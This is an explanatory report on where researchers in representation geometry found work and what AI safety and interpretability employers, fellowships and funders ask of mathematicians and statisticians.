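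### Where twelve authors went

The table follows twelve researchers who have published on the geometry of representations. It includes all four people who wrote the Chicago paper on hierarchies and all three who wrote the theory of feature manifolds. Engels and Michaud wrote about how models represent days and months as circles, Gurnee about how Claude counts characters, and Karkada about why months form a circle. Michael Pearce is the first author of a 2025 study of how Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, represents the tree of life. The entries for Modell and Whiteley come from their 2025 paper, and both researchers may have moved since.

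| Researcher | Latest traceable position | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Engels | AGI Safety and Alignment team, Google DeepMind | Safety |
| Wes Gurnee | Interpretability team, Anthropic | Interpretability |
| Michael Pearce | Goodfire | Interpretability of scientific models |
| Yibo Jiang | Jump Trading | Finance |
| Yo Joong Choe | Assistant professor, INSEAD | Academic |
| Victor Veitch | University of Chicago, with a second post at Google | Academic |
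| Alexander Modell | Imperial College London | Academic |
| Patrick Rubin-Delanchy | University of Edinburgh | Academic |
| Nick Whiteley | University of Bristol | Academic |
| Kiho Park | Doctoral student at Chicago, due to finish in 2026 | Later post unknown |
| Eric Michaud | Resident at Goodfire, summer 2025 | Later post unknown |
| Dhruva Karkada | Doctoral student at Berkeley | Later post unknown |

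Of the nine people with a known post, three work on safety or interpretability, five are academics and one works in finance. The nine are not a random sample of the field. They wrote some of the best-known papers on the subject, which probably helped them find jobs of every kind, and people who join a famous laboratory are easier to trace than people who leave research. Even if the sample were random, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share in safety or interpretability would run from about 7 to 70 percent.

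Engels has the most direct path from geometry to safety. According to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile by MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, he was a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's group before he joined Google DeepMind. His team there works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. His current subjects are alignment stress testing and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. His recent posts discuss how to discover what a model does in important settings and how models acquire undesirable traits. He has clearly kept working on one part of the geometry, probes, since a publication list kept by Conmy, a colleague, includes a 2026 paper that Engels co-wrote on probes for production use with Google's Gemini models.

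MATS's *Wes Gurnee* describes how Gurnee joined the same programme's winter 2022–23 cohort of 58 fellows and worked with Neel Nanda on extracting concepts from superposition. He then finished a doctorate at MIT and went to Anthropic. He did the study of character counts there, so it can't have led to the job, but his earlier work on superposition may have.

Pearce has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford, where he studied evolving populations and ecosystems. He was in the summer 2024 MATS cohort and then took a job at Goodfire, an interpretability company, according to MATS's *Michael Pearce*. He works on scientific models there, so a strict count of safety jobs would exclude him and fall to two of nine.

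Among the three people with no known later post, Michaud had the job closest to this research on geometry. The company Goodfire paid Michaud to spend a summer residency in 2025 studying how feature manifolds affect the way sparse autoencoders improve with size. Michaud's CV lists this residency and a 2020 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre, a year before the doctorate began.

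That internship shows why it is hard to tell whether the research led to any of these jobs. Someone who already cares about safety may choose an interpretability thesis and later apply to safety employers, but might have found a safety job with a different thesis. To separate the effect of the research from that of prior interest, someone would need to compare these researchers with students of similar ability and motivation who studied something else, and nobody seems to have done so.

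The Chicago authors went in different directions. Choe teaches at INSEAD, a business school, and its profile of Choe emphasises statistics based on betting games and methods for evaluating forecasts. Choe's own biography also lists representation geometry, after those two subjects. On a single page, Jiang writes of wanting to use insights about representations "for alignment purposes" and announces a job as a quantitative researcher at Jump Trading, a trading firm. Conference slides by Park and colleagues from April 2025 gave 2026 as Park's graduation year, but Park's own page dates from the third year of the doctorate. An old page by Karkada likewise goes no further than graduate study in physics.

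### What the advertisements ask for

The next table compares six roles at five employers. The sources are Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), Goodfire's *Research Scientist*, and a 2026 advertisement by Timaeus, a research organisation of about 20 people. The table leaves out government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

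| Role | Research background | Engineering | Proofs or statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scientist | Strong record in any science, and some interpretability work | Python; everyone writes code and runs experiments | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, researcher | PhD or research experience in computer science, machine learning or a related field | At least two years of research engineering | "Quantitative reasoning" |
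| Google DeepMind, engineer | Experience of working with research teams | Three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire, scientist | PhD or equivalent in machine learning, computer science or a quantitative science | Python and PyTorch | Not mentioned |
| Timaeus, theorist | Graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science | Programming is a plus | Proving theorems |
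| Timaeus, computational statistician | Graduate degree or equivalent in a relevant field | Experiments in PyTorch, up to large language models | Expertise in sampling methods |

The four larger or better-funded employers all want people who can run experiments on big models, and none asks for geometry by name. Their experience requirements come closest to excluding a pure mathematician. OpenAI looks for two years of research engineering, and Google DeepMind for three years of comparable work. However, Google DeepMind's role is for an engineer, and an advertisement for a scientist might put more weight on theory.

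Anthropic is more flexible than the others about academic background. A geometer with good papers and one interpretability project would fit the job description, provided they like what the company calls "messy experimental science". In the description, Anthropic also names superposition, the subject of this research, as the problem its team has focused on. The company wants methods that can find the algorithms in a model's weights. Someone who proves a bound on how many features fit into a layer would have to explain how the bound helps with that.

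OpenAI's interpretability role is the best match in subject. The team studies internal representations to understand how models behave and to build models whose representations are easier to understand. But OpenAI also requires its researchers to steer their work towards "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability". Its general alignment role, *Researcher, Alignment*, is further from mathematics. For that role, OpenAI asks for a research background in computer science, data science, cognitive science or a similar field, and strong skills in designing and optimising large machine-learning systems.

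Google DeepMind's team uses interpretability for practical problems such as model forensics, which involves working out why a model behaved as it did. When the company set up an applied interpretability group in 2025, it wanted scientists and engineers who would use models' internals to make them safer in production. Its ideal candidate had machine-learning engineering experience.

These advertisements describe an ideal applicant, and employers often hire people who don't match. An undated OpenAI careers page listed 886 openings, including a "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability" and far more posts in sales, support and software. Anthropic said in April 2026, in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), that it had no open post for a manager on the interpretability team but was adding engineers and scientists. It also advertised for an engineer to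 build the systems that give its interpretability researchers secure access to frontier models.

A mathematician without engineering experience can gain some by reproducing a published experiment on an open model. For *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a student in a technical AI safety course chose to reproduce work by Sarfati and colleagues on the curve along which a small Llama model represents the mean of a distribution. The project involves collecting activations, fitting curves and steering the model, which are also routine tasks in an interpretability job. There is no evidence yet on whether such projects help people get hired.

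### An employer that wants theorems

Timaeus is the exception in the table, because it recruits mathematicians and statisticians to do mathematics and statistics. Its staff include people from algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and statistical physics. However, Timaeus works mainly in weight space, where each point is a complete setting of the network's weights, while the geometry of concepts concerns activation space.

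An example with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, illustrates the mathematics. If the loss is a² + b², only the point (0, 0) has zero loss, and the points with a loss below 0.0001 form a small disk that covers about 0.008 percent of the square. If the loss is a²b², every point on either axis has zero loss, and the points with a loss below 0.0001 cover 5.6 percent of the square, about 700 times as much. The axes cross at the origin, forming a singularity. The usual approximations in statistics fail there because they treat the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to work out how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the threshold falls. Bayesian learning favors regions that shrink slowly, because they contain more of the settings that fit the data well.

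Nobody can calculate such a volume exactly in a network with billions of weights, so Timaeus relies on sampling algorithms. These explore the neighbourhood of a trained network by following the gradient of the loss while adding random noise. A computational statistician would check whether the samplers have converged, design more efficient ones and make them work on large models. A statistician with a background in Markov chain Monte Carlo would already know the central difficulties. Applicants don't need to know singular learning theory well, and experience with proof languages such as Lean is a plus for theorists.

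Very few such jobs exist. The advertisement, with a first deadline at the end of April 2026, was for one engineer and three research scientists, with the scientist posts to be split among theorists, statisticians and experimentalists. Salaries ran from 80,000 to 200,000 dollars. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (2026) listed a salary of 350,000 to 850,000 dollars in July.

A few theorists work elsewhere in safety. Eric Neyman, according to MATS's page on him, is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which is trying to give interpretability a systematic theoretical basis. His doctorate at Columbia was on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, roughly the study of how to form and combine probability estimates efficiently. The center therefore hired a theorist from outside both interpretability and geometry.

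### Fellowships and funding

Fellowships are often easier to enter than permanent jobs. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which had a cohort starting on 20 July 2026, offered funding and mentorship to technically promising people "regardless of previous experience". Goodfire has offered a shorter fellowship, in which an early-career researcher or engineer completes one project in one or two months (*Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*). It strongly preferred applicants who could move into a full-time job afterwards, so for some fellows the project also serves as a trial for a full-time job.

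For an established academic, the most suitable scheme is the one Timaeus was launching in 2026. Its fellows are tenured faculty and senior researchers who contribute to Timaeus's research but keep their university posts. None of these three schemes is reserved for mathematicians or statisticians. Timaeus is the clearest case of safety funding reaching people in these fields, since its money comes partly from the UK AI Security Institute and partly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

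Gurnee and Pearce both took part in MATS. Each had a strong technical background before joining, so their success doesn't show how much the programme added. Still, it gave them both experience of supervised interpretability research, which Anthropic explicitly requests and a typical mathematics doctorate doesn't provide.

### The case for studying geometry, and the doubts

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) is the fullest argument by an employer for this research. It compares a network's geometry to the data structures of a computer program. It is hard to explain how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing how it represents them. Goodfire's researchers argue that, similarly, nobody can fully explain a network's computations without knowing how the network represents their inputs. They expect this knowledge to help engineers predict failures, audit models and change how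 training shapes them.

Their main demonstration uses a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The network arranges images along a curve according to the car's position. Moving the representation along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills, while moving it in a straight line produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to a distant position. In a language model, the researchers found a curve of words ordered by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder spread this curve over 23 features. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor" and words about absorption, but none was about rhyme.

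Both examples support the claim that researchers can miss something if they look only at single directions. Neither is a safety problem, though. A simulated car has a single known position, whereas nobody knows the right coordinates for a concept such as deception. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in interpretability being useful. On its *Research* page, four of the 18 items from January to mid-June 2026 concern the geometry of representations. Others are about using model internals to detect undesirable behaviour, reduce hallucinations or study disease. Geometry is therefore one of several lines of research at Goodfire, and the company asks for deep familiarity with large models in its job advertisement.

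Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that over the previous year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call a pragmatic approach. They start with a safety problem and choose a method for it, rather than setting out to understand the whole network. In March 2025 the team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after ordinary linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests. Engels and Nanda co-wrote an ICML paper that year on whether sparse autoencoders are useful, listed in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*.

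These doubts concern elaborate methods that require more resources than a linear probe and don't beat it, rather than geometry as a whole. Linear probes themselves rely on directions in activation space, and Google DeepMind has continued to develop probes for its products. Sparse autoencoders also have practical uses elsewhere. Goodfire reported in October 2025 that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, was using probes built on sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information. Research on curves would meet the equivalent test if a method that follows the curve beat the best linear probe or steering vector on a safety task by enough to justify the effort. Researchers have found cases where following a curve steers a model more cleanly, but in settings such as number sequences and simulated cars.

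Employers' preferences also change faster than academic careers. Google DeepMind's team changed its approach within about a year, and Anthropic's team now favours research that should help within 6 to 18 months, while a doctorate takes several times as long. A student who chooses a narrow topic because a company wants it today may find that the company no longer wants it by graduation. Skill in designing experiments, estimating uncertainty and working with large models should stay useful through several such changes. Geometers also have a reason to learn about computation. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, a summary of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, treats finding a manifold as only half the task.

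None of this shows that anyone was hired because of their work on geometry. Michaud's residency is the most likely case, because its topic was feature manifolds. Engels now works mostly on other things, and his employer could have valued his programming, publications or knowledge of sparse autoencoders just as much as his work on circles. Settling the question would require interview records or a survey of hiring managers, and neither is public.

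### What changes when AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the work that employers used to need specialists for. In the research on atomic features, AI proved the final theorems and Lean checked them. Timaeus says that its AI assistants do theoretical calculations, write code and run experiments. It now regards checking and supervising the work, rather than doing it, as the main bottleneck.

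As a result, Timaeus now favours people who can quickly judge work they didn't produce, spot the parts most likely to be wrong and set tasks whose results are easy to check. It compares this to supervising graduate students, and says applicants who have done so will stand out. That should help academics, who may have years of such experience but little recent practice in programming.

Other employers have changed their tools more visibly than their requirements. Anthropic's advertisement online in July 2026 lists the same qualities as an undated, probably older version, including a strong scientific record, interpretability experience and Python. The only clear difference is the top of the pay range, which was 560,000 dollars in the undated version and 850,000 in July. Neither version lists experience in supervising AI agents, and neither does OpenAI's advertisement of March 2026. Advertisements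 can lag behind what interviewers test, so this is weak evidence that the companies want the same kind of people as before.

Goodfire's later *Research Scientist* listing describes the company's business as building "interpretability agents and infrastructure". Goodfire is developing agents to study how networks compute with geometric structures. It expects agents to collect far more data than human researchers could, leaving people to look for general laws. According to The Transmitter's article *Trenton Bricken*, a researcher on Anthropic's alignment team is working to let Claude audit models for misalignment automatically. OpenAI lists a research post on the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. These jobs require people who can judge whether an automated result is trustworthy.

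Mathematicians can help judge whether a theorem applies to a language model. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the model satisfies them. For example, if two features can be active together, no finite collection of texts is varied enough to meet the assumptions of the theorem on atomic features. An AI system could point this out too, but someone still has to decide whether the failure matters for the intended use. Experiments also require judgment: an agent could fit thousands of simplices to a model's vocabulary in an afternoon, and a statistician would ask how many simplices random vectors produce.

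It is hard to predict whether AI-written proofs will lead to more jobs for mathematicians or fewer. Employers will need fewer people to write proofs if AI can produce them easily. But they may need more people to check results if AI produces many more of them, unless AI also does most of the checking. Employers have not published figures showing which effect is larger, and Timaeus is too small for its hiring to show this.

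### Helping from a university

Research can help safety even if its authors never work for a safety employer. The interpretability company Goodfire published an article on neural geometry that builds on papers by Park, Engels, Modell, Karkada, Fu and their coauthors, most of whom did the work at universities. The company therefore used this research to choose its own questions without needing to hire the researchers. The papers are openly published, so every other laboratory can use the results too.

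In *Victor Veitch*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Veitch gives two reasons for working on AI safety. He thinks strong AI could plausibly arrive soon and would affect the rest of human history, and he finds that safety leads to fundamental problems about machine learning. The second reason would make the research worth doing for a statistician even if no company ever used it. According to the University of Chicago's *Victor Veitch*, he is both a faculty member and a research scientist at Google, so an academic doesn't always have to choose between university and industry.

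Academic statistics also offers more recognition than the list of machine-learning conferences suggests. In November 2025 Rubin-Delanchy spoke about the theory of feature manifolds in the statistics seminar at Cambridge. The announcement, *The manifold hypothesis in science & AI* (Rubin-Delanchy, 2025), also lists a related paper with Whiteley and Annie Gray on the statistics of data that lie near a manifold. That paper was due to appear with published comments from other statisticians in Series B of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, one of the discipline's leading journals. A young statistician could therefore develop the theory for data in general, publish it in a journal that statistics departments value, and apply it to language models in separate papers.

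The benefit to safety is harder to demonstrate from a university. A citation in a company's article is evidence that someone found a result interesting, not that it made a model safer. Better evidence would be that a company changed a monitor or training method because of a published theorem or measurement, and tested how much the change helped. Probes come closest because companies already use them, but statisticians had studied linear classifiers for decades before anyone applied them to language models. No comparable case is on record for curves and polytopes.

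A student who wants a safety job would benefit from spending part of a geometry doctorate on experiments with large models and applying for a fellowship before graduating, because most advertised posts require that experience. A tenured professor already has an income, so can work on a theorem that no employer needs this year. If the theorem turns out to be useful, companies can read it, and a scheme such as the Timaeus fellowship lets the professor help apply it without resigning.
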